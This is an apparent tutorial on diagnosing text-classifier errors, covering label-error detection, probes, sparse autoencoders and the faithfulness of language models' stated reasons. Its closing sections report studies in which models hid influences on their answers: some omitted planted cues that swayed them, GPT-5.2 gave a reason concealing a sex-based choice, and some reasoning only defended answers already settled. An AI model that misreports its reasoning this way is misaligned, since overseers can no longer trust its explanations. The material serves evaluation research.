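Retrieved examples do not always decide the label. In one set-up in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a program retrieves the ten closest posts for each label from the social network Bluesky and gives them to a general AI model as examples. The model then chooses the label, and the examples may have any amount of influence on that choice, or none. Showing the retrieved posts to a user is a faithful explanation when their votes decide the label, but it would not be in this set-up.

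### Storage and privacy

A neighbour vote requires storing the representations of all the training examples for as long as the classifier is in use. For E-SNLI's 549,361 pairs and DeBERTa-large's 1,024 numbers per text, this takes about 2.2 gigabytes. Storing all 24 layers, as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors would, takes about 54 gigabytes. The original texts must also be kept if anyone wants to read them.

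Privacy is often the more serious obstacle. Attackers sometimes try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) points out that explanations by example let them know for certain, because they display the training records themselves. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls displaying influential training data a direct breach of privacy. If a classifier was trained on private messages or medical notes, it may be appropriate to show the neighbours only to investigators who already have permission to read the data.

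Word scores reveal less, but they can still leak private information. According to *SoK* (2026), an overview of privacy attacks that use explanations, the spread of a model's gradient scores can differ between training records and other records. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation also leaked information about which records were in the training data, though generally less than plain gradients.

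## Finding and correcting wrong labels in the training data

The training comments nearest to "dogs pee more than they poo" were insults and sexual remarks, and their "toxic" labels look right. If the search had also returned "our puppy has to pee every hour", labelled toxic, the investigator would suspect that the classifier had learned its mistake from wrong labels. Reading the neighbours and the most influential examples may turn up a few wrong labels. To find the rest among 160,000 comments, the investigator needs a program that ranks training examples by how likely their labels are to be wrong, so that people only have to check the top of the list.

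### Loss on texts the model has not seen

The simplest detector ranks examples by the model's loss on their reference labels. A label to which the model assigns a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one at 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. The ranking works much better if the model did not train on the example, because a model can memorise a wrong label and give it a low loss. Cross-validation avoids this problem. The investigator splits the training data into four parts, trains a model on three of them, computes the losses on the fourth, and repeats until every part has been held out.

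In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 and ranked held-out texts by loss, highest first. For IMDB, they estimated the number of label errors and had crowd workers check that many reviews from the top of the list. The workers confirmed that 68% of these were mislabelled. The paper also tested the ranking on SNLI sentence pairs after replacing 5% of the labels with labels chosen by dissenting annotators. The top 5% of the list contained 45% of these wrong labels, and the top 10% contained 66%.

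Such human mistakes are harder to find than random ones. Chong and colleagues found that randomly changed labels had distinctly high losses, while the losses of human mistakes overlapped with those of correct labels. Human mistakes depend on the text, so a model can learn to repeat them. If annotators had labelled most harmless comments containing "pee" as toxic, a model trained on three quarters of the data would also predict "toxic" for such comments in the remaining quarter, and the wrong labels there would have low losses. When the investigator already suspects a word, it is safer to have people relabel every training comment that contains it.

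### Confident learning

A ranking doesn't provide a cutoff. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) proposed a rule that uses probabilities from cross-validation and sets a separate threshold for each label. The threshold for "toxic" is the average probability of "toxic" among the comments labelled toxic, and the threshold for "non-toxic" is calculated the same way. The method flags an example if the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels reach theirs, it chooses the most probable one.

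Suppose the thresholds are 0.70 for "toxic" and 0.95 for "non-toxic". The method flags a comment labelled "toxic" if the model gives "non-toxic" a probability of 0.97, but not if the probability is 0.80, even though the model would predict "non-toxic" in both cases. It flags a comment labelled "non-toxic" if the model gives "toxic" a probability of at least 0.70. The separate thresholds compensate for a model that tends to assign higher confidence to one label than to the other.

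Counting the flagged examples gives a table of how often each label seems to have been used in place of each other label. The theory behind the method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label, not on the text. This is reasonable if annotators sometimes confuse leopards with jaguars, but it would be false if they mislabelled harmless comments mainly when the comments mentioned bodily functions.

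The quality of the model seems to matter more than the thresholds. Adding confident learning to Chong and colleagues' combination of three DeBERTa models raised the share of errors found in the top 5% of the SNLI pairs only from 46% to 47%.

### Averages over the training run

Cross-validation takes several extra training runs. A faster method works because models tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. It records the probability the model gives each example's label after every epoch, or pass through the training data, and averages the results. A wrong label might have probabilities of 0.20, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.99 over four epochs, and a correct one 0.90, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99. Both end at 0.99, but their averages are 0.64 and 0.96.

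Dataset cartography (2020) combines this average with the standard deviation over the epochs. Examples with a low average and little variation are the most suspect, because the model kept predicting a different label. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many detectors on images and tabular data, but not on text. No detector was best in every test, but one based on averaged probabilities was consistently near the top. It scores each example by how much the averaged probability of the most likely other label exceeds that of the assigned label.

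### Disagreement with the neighbours

A wrong label can also stand out because similar texts have a different one. Rajani and colleagues tested this by deliberately mislabelling 10% of their 1,666 SNLI training examples and fine-tuning BERT on the result. They then ran the validation pairs through BERT and looked up the nearest training example for each. They marked that example as suspicious if its label differed from BERT's prediction for the validation pair.

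The precision was 0.84 and the recall 0.73, averaged over three random seeds. With about 167 wrong labels, that corresponds to a list of roughly 145 examples, of which 122 were mislabelled. To find the same share by ranking the training examples by loss, Rajani and colleagues had to check about 65% of the data, or 1,080 examples. This was barely better than checking examples in random order, which would have required 73%. Unlike Chong and colleagues, they used the loss on examples the model had trained on.

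This kind of search can only find training examples that are the nearest neighbour of some validation text. Rajani and colleagues had 9,842 validation pairs, about six for each training example, but most projects have far fewer. The errors were also planted, so recall may be lower for human mistakes.

In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) compared each training text with the most similar texts in a sample of 1,000 validation texts and counted how many had the same label. When they randomly changed 10% of the training labels, detection accuracy was 89% on web search results with eight topics and 73% on IMDB. When they instead changed the labels of texts that were similar to each other, accuracy fell to 64% and 63%. This is a serious weakness, because errors concentrated on one kind of text are the most likely to produce a surprising label. It would probably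 be worse without a correctly labelled validation sample, because mislabelled texts would then be compared with neighbours that have the same wrong label.

### When the model has memorised its wrong labels

Fine-tuning tends to group representations by label, so once the model has fitted an example's wrong label, that example may lie among others whose labels match its own. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using photographs of ten kinds of object with human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. The table gives the percentage of training photographs that four methods flagged early and late in training.

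| Method | After 2 epochs | After 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from label | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Representation closer to another label's average | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Most of the ten nearest neighbours have another label | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Label-swap audit | 38.8% | 28.9% |

After two epochs, all four methods came fairly close to the true figure. After 40 epochs, the model predicted nearly every wrong label it had trained on, and the neighbour vote flagged only 9% of the labels as suspicious. The investigator should therefore check the classifier's accuracy on its own training data first. If it is close to 100%, a short list of suspicious labels is not evidence that the data are clean.

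### Self-influence and the label-swap audit

TracIn, which estimates influence from gradients at saved checkpoints, can also measure a training example's influence on itself. This self-influence is the squared length of the example's gradient, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints. An example with a wrong label tends to have high self-influence because the model fits it badly at first. In a two-label head, each checkpoint contributes an amount proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the example's label. This factor is 0.81 when p is 0.1 at an early checkpoint, but 0.0001 when p is 0.99 at the end. Self-influence computed from the final model alone therefore becomes small as the loss does, but the sum over checkpoints still includes the large early values.

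Li and colleagues designed the label-swap audit for investigators who have only the final model and its training data. For each example, the audit computes the gradient of the loss with respect to certain weights in the model's last four layers. It then takes the absolute values of the entries and divides each by their sum to get what Li and colleagues call a gradient allocation. The division cancels the shrinking factor 1 − p, so gradients of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.006, 0.003, 0.001) have the same allocation.

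The audit next averages the allocations of all the examples with the same label. An example's fit to a label is its cosine similarity to that label's average minus its highest similarity to any other label's average. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", and its allocation has a similarity of 0.60 to the dog average and 0.66 to the cat average, so its fit is −0.06. The audit then recomputes the allocation as if the label were "cat". If the similarities are now 0.80 to the cat average and 0.62 to the dog average, the fit is 0.18. Because the fit is higher with "cat", the audit flags the photograph and proposes that label. The rule needs no threshold and no examples with verified labels.

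With only two labels, the comparison adds almost nothing, because the gradients for "toxic" and "non-toxic" point in exactly opposite directions and have the same allocation once the signs are removed. The audit in effect only checks which label's average the comment is closer to.

The audit's accuracy also depends on which layers it uses. In the image experiments, an audit that used only the classification head did far worse on fitted models than one that used the last four layers.

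### Why text is harder

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTa and a small Qwen language model on text in which 37% to 40% of the labels were wrong, in nine combinations of model and data. The table compares the detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Needs | Images, mean of 22 settings | Text, mean of 9 settings |
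|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Final model's outputs | 0.838 | 0.564 |
| Vote of ten neighbours | Final model's representations | 0.733 | 0.534 |
| Self-influence, final model | Gradients | 0.827 | 0.556 |
| Label-swap audit | Gradients | 0.949 | 0.723 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | Gradients and saved checkpoints | 0.935 | 0.760 |

On text, the label-swap audit was clearly the best of the scores from the final model; the others averaged between 0.53 and 0.58. TracIn scored higher than the label-swap audit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

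An AUC of 0.723 is still modest, and the audit flagged few of the wrong labels. On news articles with 37.4% wrong labels, the audit of RoBERTa flagged about 1% of the examples and caught about 2% of the wrong labels. The average AUC was 0.68 on two-label tasks and 0.76 on tasks with three or four labels. This difference is consistent with the algebra, but there may be another reason for it. If half the examples in a two-label task had the wrong label, there would be nothing to learn, so an error rate of 40% is already close to the worst case. Most real collections have far fewer errors, and Li and colleagues' text experiments do not show how the audit performs on them.

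Someone who can retrain the classifier should therefore look for wrong labels before the model memorises them. On the photographs with 39.4% wrong labels, the ordinary loss had an AUC of 0.98 after two epochs and 0.76 after 40. On three of the text tasks, where about 40% of the labels were wrong, the audit flagged 40% to 47% of the examples after one epoch. Training a fresh copy for one epoch takes much less computation than cross-validation.

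### Estimating how many labels are wrong

The share of examples that a detector flags is not the share of wrong labels. The two are related by an identity:

flagged share = true share × recall / precision

Suppose 400 of 1,000 labels (40%) are wrong. A detector with a recall of 0.6 finds 240 of them. If its precision is 0.96, those 240 are 96% of the labels it flags, so it flags 250 in total. That is 25% of all labels, which agrees with 0.40 × 0.6 / 0.96.

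When precision is higher than recall, as it is here, the flagged share is a lower bound on the share of labels that are wrong. When precision and recall are equal, the flagged share equals the true share, even if half the flagged labels are correct and half the wrong ones were missed. A plausible total is therefore not evidence that the right examples were flagged. The investigator can estimate precision by relabelling a random sample of the flagged examples, and recall by also relabelling a sample of the others.

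Li and colleagues describe the audit's count for a fitted model as a lower bound on the number of wrong labels, but this holds only if the model has fitted those labels. In one RoBERTa run on pairs of questions, the model apparently had not. The audit flagged 46.7% of the examples when 38.8% of the labels were wrong, with a precision of only 0.54.

### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

A label that a program flags as suspicious may be one that careful people disagree about. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a second round of annotation to separate errors from valid disagreement. Annotators first labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each explanation supported its label. Two different labels for the same pair can both be valid if each has a sound reason, but a label with no sound reason is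 an error. GPT-4 was the best automatic method at telling errors from valid disagreement, but it did worse than people.

The way people relabel also affects how many errors they seem to find. An earlier check by crowd workers estimated that 2.9% of IMDB's test labels are wrong, but some workers had spent unreasonably little time on the reviews. Chong and colleagues repeated the check with stricter conditions for workers, and the number of rejected labels fell from 725 to 541, or 2.2%. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.13 to 0.46. Even then, the workers agreed on a new label for only 183 of the 541 reviews and reached no majority on the other 358.

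If most reviewers agree on a new label, the investigator can correct the old one. If no label gets a majority, it is better to record the individual votes than to force a new label or delete the text. Deleting every disputed text would remove the difficult cases that are most important for training the classifier.

### Relabelling or removing the examples

People should relabel the suspicious examples when there are few enough. The list to relabel should include the surprising text's nearest neighbours, the examples with the most influence on its label, all training texts containing the suspected word, and the examples a detector flagged. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) similarly uses language models to direct human reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong in two collections of logic problems.

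Automatic relabelling is riskier. Dang and colleagues replaced suspicious labels with the most common label among similar texts, if it was common enough, and retrained BERT. On IMDB, test accuracy fell by 1.2 points when the errors were random and rose by 1.5 points when they were what the paper calls ambiguity errors, which always change a given label into the same other label. IMDB has only two labels, so the two kinds of error are the same there and the results are in effect repetitions of one experiment. The gap between them shows how unreliable the benefit is. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reports that Docta, an existing correction tool, raised the error rate from 40% to 48% in one case.

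Removing the flagged examples avoids introducing new wrong labels, but it also removes useful data. Retraining after removing the same number of random examples shows how much of the change in accuracy comes from having less data. Li and colleagues made this comparison only on images. When 39.4% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose from 72.1% to 89.1% after they removed the flagged examples, and to 73.0% after they removed random ones.

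The results are much weaker on text. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) used a Russian version of BERT on three datasets. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the labels.

| Data and detector | Removed | All data kept | Flagged removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, confident learning | 3.8% | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
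| Emotion, cartography | 9.3% | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| Acceptability, confident learning | 18.4% | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
| Acceptability, cartography | 14.5% | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Entailment, confident learning | 35.5% | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |
| Entailment, cartography | 11.0% | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

Removing flagged examples usually did less harm than removing random ones, but it beat training on the full data only once, by 0.013. The test set for that task had roughly 290 sentence pairs, so the gain is about four pairs in a single training run and may be chance. In the same task, 35.5% of the examples were flagged. Shevchenko and Bruches interpret this as a sign of many wrong labels, but nobody relabelled the flagged examples. The classifier was weak on this task, and many of the flags may be its own mistakes. On the acceptability task, where the model judges whether a sentence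 is good Russian, 82% of the examples that confident learning flagged had the rarer label, "unacceptable". Removing them left the classifier with fewer examples of the label it most needed to learn.

### Checking the original label again

Average accuracy can improve even if the repair didn't fix the label that started the investigation, so the investigator should repeat the retraining test used for influence. The test compares the dog comment's probability of "toxic" across several runs with the old labels and several with the repaired data. If the repair removed examples, the test also includes several runs with examples removed at random.

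Suppose the dog comment's average probability of being toxic is 0.80 with the old labels, 0.78 after random removal and 0.30 after removal of the mislabelled "pee" comments. If the runs within each group differ by only a few hundredths, the wrong labels were a cause of the mistake. New harmless sentences with "pee" should also get lower scores, while real insults with the word should still get high ones. If every run still labels the dog comment toxic, the remaining training comments may be correctly labelled but include many insults with "pee" and hardly any harmless uses. The remedy is then to add harmless comments with the word.

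## Reading concepts inside the model and the reasons it states

If all the training comments containing "pee" are correctly labelled insults, the investigator knows where the dog comment's label probably came from, but not what the classifier learned. It may react to that one word, to any mention of bodily functions, or to a childish tone, and each would cause different errors on new comments. Properties broader than a single word, such as the last two, are called concepts, and investigators look for them in the model's internal values. If the classifier is a language model that answers in words, they can also prompt it to give a reason.

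### Testing for a known concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of a text from the model's representation of it. To look for the concept of bodily functions, the investigator labels several hundred comments by whether they mention a bodily function, runs them through the toxicity classifier and stores the 768 numbers that represent each comment. They train the probe on some of the comments and test it on the rest. If it does much better than always guessing the more common label, the representation contains information about the property.

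The classifier may still not use a property that a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, concludes that a probe can show that a representation correlates with a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its predictions. BERT learned a lot about language before anyone trained it on toxic comments, so probes will find many properties that have nothing to do with toxicity.

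One remedy is to remove the property and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's representations, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than guessing. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word at each position, compared with 94% of the time before the removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

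| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common answer | Words named after removal | Words named after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Broad word class | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Detailed word class | 90% | 13% | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

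The probe could detect the ends of phrases fairly well, but removing that information made no difference. The control matters most in the last row, where removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

If the classification head is a single linear layer, you can calculate the effect of removing one direction from the last layer with simple arithmetic. Let h be the representation, w the head's weights for "toxic" minus those for "non-toxic", and v the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing v lowers the gap between the "toxic" and "non-toxic" scores by (h·v)(w·v). If h·v is 2 and w·v is 0.6, the dog comment's gap falls from 1.5 to 0.3, and its probability of "toxic" from 0.82 to 0.57. If w·v is zero, the head doesn't use that direction, even if the probe detects the concept accurately.

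Even a large effect may come from a different property. If most of the comments about bodily functions are insults, the probe will partly learn to detect insults. The investigator should therefore train it on equal numbers of insulting and harmless comments, both among those that mention bodily functions and among those that don't.

### Finding concepts with a sparse autoencoder

Probes find only the properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without being told what they are. It is a small network that turns a representation into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the representation from them:

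z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the representation, z holds the features' activations, and ĥ is the rebuilt representation. The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. In a common version, σ keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise. People then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

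*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining such features in text classifiers. The paper's example is a BERT model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, and 8 are active for each token. One feature activates on mentions of Nintendo's game consoles, another on discussions of hostages, and a third on the first number in a sports score.

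### Diagnosing an error with SAEfarer

Suppose this model labels a technology article as Business. The investigator first needs to know which features are active on the article. SAEfarer lets users test one feature on a text they type in, but it doesn't list all the features the text activates, although most participants in a pilot study wanted such a list. The investigator can get the list by running the article through BERT and the encoder.

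The next step is to open each feature's confusion matrix, which counts the reference and predicted labels of all articles that activate the feature on at least one token. For example, a feature might be active on 200 articles, of which 30 (15%) are technology articles labelled Business. If the share in the whole dataset is 2%, the feature is worth examining. SAEfarer can also rank all features by this share, so an investigator can start from a type of error instead of a single article. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature linked to this confusion between Sci/Tech and Business.

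A third view groups the articles by how strongly they activate the feature and shows the average probability of each label in each group. If the probability of Business rises with the activation, the feature is more likely to have contributed to that label.

Finally, the investigator reads the articles, in full if possible. SAEfarer shows only a few words around the most active token. Some participants found features with high error rates where the model's apparent mistakes seemed reasonable, but they couldn't tell from these snippets whether the model or the reference label was wrong.

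Articles that activate the feature only weakly are also important to read. One feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons, but also responded weakly to troops, threats and international conflict in general. Another seemed to stand for the Space Shuttle but also activated weakly on the verb "shuttled". SAEfarer's error rankings count every activation, however weak, so some errors linked to a feature may come from texts that have little to do with its name.

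In the pilot study, five doctoral students each explored the news model for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful, but the study didn't measure whether their diagnoses were correct. Kerrigan and colleagues also state that the rankings show correlation, not cause. A feature for company names could be active on many mislabelled articles while a different feature pushes the label towards Business.

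### Switching a feature off

To test whether the feature caused the label, the investigator sets its activation to zero, rebuilds the representation and lets the classifier finish its calculation. Rebuilding is never perfect, so the investigator should compare the result with that from a representation rebuilt without any change. Suppose the score gap is 1.5 originally, 1.4 after plain rebuilding and −0.2 with the feature switched off. The label flips, and the gap falls by 1.7 in total, of which 0.1 comes from rebuilding and 1.6 from the feature. Switching off a few other features that are about equally active shows whether an effect of this size is unusual.

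In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) used this check to compare five ways of finding concepts. They tested seven models, from BERT to Llama with eight billion weights, on news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. They had each method find 20 concepts per model and dataset. Their own method, ClassifSAE, extends an ordinary sparse autoencoder by training a small classifier with it to reproduce the model's labels from a subset of the features, which gathers the relevant concepts in that subset. It also penalizes features that are active on more than 10% of the texts.

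The table compares three of the methods. "Labels flipped" is the share of texts whose label changed when the researchers switched off a concept that was active on them. "Similarity" is a separate sentence model's measure of how alike the texts that share a concept are, and higher is better.

| Method | BERT, labels flipped | BERT, similarity | Llama, labels flipped | Llama, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
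| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |

HI-Concept's training rewards concepts for changing the model's output, and its concepts had by far the largest effect on BERT. But on average each concept was active on 39% of the texts, and those texts had less in common, so the concepts would be harder to name. Le Bail and colleagues see this as a trade-off between how much concepts affect the output and how easily people can understand them. However, their similarity measure probably favours shared topics, so it may undervalue a concept such as sarcasm, which occurs in texts about many subjects.

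Even with ClassifSAE, switching off one of BERT's concepts left about nine in ten labels unchanged. Most labels therefore depend on more than one concept, so an investigator should watch the score gap as well as the label and try switching off several concepts together. ClassifSAE is quick enough to use on a single problem, since training it for BERT on the news data took less than three minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

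### A classifier built from named features

A developer can also replace the classification head with one that uses only named features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors of AI-written text, whose mistakes can lead to false accusations. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to four layers of Gemma, a language model with about two billion weights. Another language model read 10 documents per feature and wrote a description of up to 20 words. It then predicted from the description alone how strongly each of 50 documents would activate the feature. The researchers kept only features whose predicted and actual activations had a rank correlation above 0.7, and trained a logistic regression on them. The result resembles a bag-of-words classifier, with named features in place of words.

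The table gives F1 scores. The third row uses Gemma as it was before anyone trained it to detect AI text.

| Detector | Texts like the training data | Texts from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma with its own head | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Named features of fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 |
| Named features of the original Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Counts of grammatical and stylistic features | 77.9 | 72.0 |

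The fine-tuned model lost little accuracy when it used named features, and features from the original Gemma worked far better on unfamiliar texts. But as with a vote among neighbours, the explanations apply to the new classifier, not the one it replaced.

The features also exposed probable shortcuts. Nearly every detector was almost perfect on academic peer reviews. One influential feature, described as double colons after bold headings, was active on 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another, the word "see" used to point the reader elsewhere, was active on 42,744 reviews by people and 755 by AI. A person who put double colons after bold headings could easily be flagged as AI, and the feature list would show why.

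To check the explanations, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. They compared the resulting change in the detector's score with the change predicted from the feature's importance. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, depending on the detector, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for the more varied texts. They also gave the language model the full list of active features and asked it to make AI-written documents look human. After three rounds, 60% to 100% of the labels flipped, compared with at most 8.7% for a plain request to rewrite the text. The lists therefore seem to include most of what the detectors used.

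### Estimating a feature's effect with SHAP

Switching off thousands of features one by one takes a lot of computation. One alternative is to score them with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, as if they were words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested this on GPT-2 and film-review sentences from SST-2. The researchers trained two small sentiment classifiers on the features of a sparse autoencoder and computed a SHAP score for each feature. They then turned up each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of predicting "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

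The size of a feature's SHAP score was only weakly related to the size of its measured effect, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.28. The scores did not reliably indicate whether a feature favoured "wonderful" or "awful", as the correlations for direction were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero.

This was a hard test for the SHAP scores because they explained the small classifiers, while the effects were measured on GPT-2's own choice of words. An investigator can avoid this mismatch by measuring both the scores and the effects on the label in question. Until someone shows that the scores do better there, they are useful for choosing which features to switch off, but they can't replace switching them off.

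### Wrong names and unstable features

A feature's name can be wrong even if it fits every example. Dugan and colleagues describe a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the data contain "Tom" only in that position, the description "the word Tom" will get a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of their descriptions were almost exactly right and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. An investigator should therefore test a name on new sentences. If the name "bodily functions" is right, the feature should activate on "our puppy has to pee every hour" but not on insults that mention no bodily function.

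Features also differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama, changing only the random seed. Just 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the representation, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, note that the concept someone is looking for may be split across several features, mixed with other concepts or missing altogether.

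More recent work suggests that the instability is less damaging than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare words or spellings. It therefore makes sense to train two autoencoders and trust a feature more if it appears in both. But a feature for "pee", like these unstable ones, might not reappear, so the word may have affected the label even if no such feature is found. Editing the comment is a better way to test a single word.

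Concept methods can also take a long time to find a simple fault. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone investigates an emotion classifier whose word scores look plausible although its labels are wrong. The concepts suggest that the model confuses fear with sadness, and the cause turns out to be a label list in the wrong order. Running the classifier on a dozen texts with obvious labels would have revealed the error in minutes.

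### Asking a language model for its reason

People who classify text by prompting a large language model can ask it to explain the label. The model generates the explanation one token at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. If that text already includes the label "toxic", a likely continuation is a good argument for "toxic". No step in this process looks up the internal values that decided the label and reports them.

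The explanation may still be informative, because the same weights produced both the label and the reason. If someone instead asks a chatbot why a separate BERT classifier labelled the dog comment toxic, the chatbot can only guess from the text, as any reader could.

### Changing what the reason mentions

Suppose a language model labels the dog comment toxic and explains that "pee" is crude. The investigator can replace "pee" with "urinate" and submit the comment in a new conversation, so that the earlier label can't influence the answer. If the label stays the same, the reason was at best incomplete. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses this idea to measure how faithful a model's explanations are. It compares how much each concept in a question affects the model's answer with how often the explanations mention that concept as an influence. The explanations are more faithful when the two agree more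 closely.

The reverse version of this test is to change the text first and then read the model's stated reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this by inserting random adjectives in front of nouns. If an adjective changes the label but the new explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation counts as unfaithful. If the label stays the same, the test gives no information.

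The model can also propose an edit that would flip its label. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes checking such an edit by giving the edited text to the model in a fresh context. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models sometimes had trouble producing these edits, and that when they produced one, their label for the edited text often contradicted their own reasoning.

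A fourth test changes the explanation but not the text. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the model first labels a text with its own explanation included in the prompt. It then rewrites the explanation to support another label and classifies the text again using the new explanation. If the label changes to match, the explanation counts as faithful. Passing this test is weak evidence about why the model gave the original label, because a model that outputs whichever label its prompt argues for would also pass.

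### Whether reasons help to predict other labels

The most informative results come from a test of whether reasons help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. For each question they chose a similar one from the same dataset that differed in at most two details, which made 7,000 pairs. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

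gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it reached its answer. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

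Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that it would avoid taking active measures, since the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation gave no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

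Mayne and colleagues mostly used short descriptions of people, generated from tables of data, that state each detail explicitly. A model's reasons for toxicity labels may be less reliable, since tone and context are harder to put into words. But anyone can run a small version of the test by writing down what a reason implies for ten similar comments and then checking the model's labels.

### Planting a cue

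Another test adds a cue to the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as a note suggesting which option is right. If the answer changes to match the cue, the cue influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention that influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such influence only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

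Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of cue. When a cue changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Model family and training method predicted the acknowledgment rate better than size did. For cues that play on a model's tendency to agree with others, the rate averaged 53.9%.

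A keyword count found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword may show only a mention of the cue, not an admission that it influenced the answer, and the exact rates depend on the counting method. In an earlier comparison that Young cites, three ways of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, someone who can see the reasoning should read it and not rely on the short explanation shown to users.

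A moderation system's prompt can accidentally include cues of this kind, such as a note that users have reported the post, the author's name, or the labels of earlier posts. The investigator should remove each of these and rerun the text, whatever the model's stated reason.

### Reasoning before the label and justification after it

A justification requested after the label can't have influenced it. Reasoning written before the label is better evidence, because it is part of the input the model uses to generate the label, but it still isn't proof of why the model chose that label. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that on some tasks a simple probe could read the final answer from the model's internal values before the model had written any reasoning. In such cases the reasoning may only defend an answer that was already settled, although a probe's success doesn't prove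 that the information it read determined the final answer.

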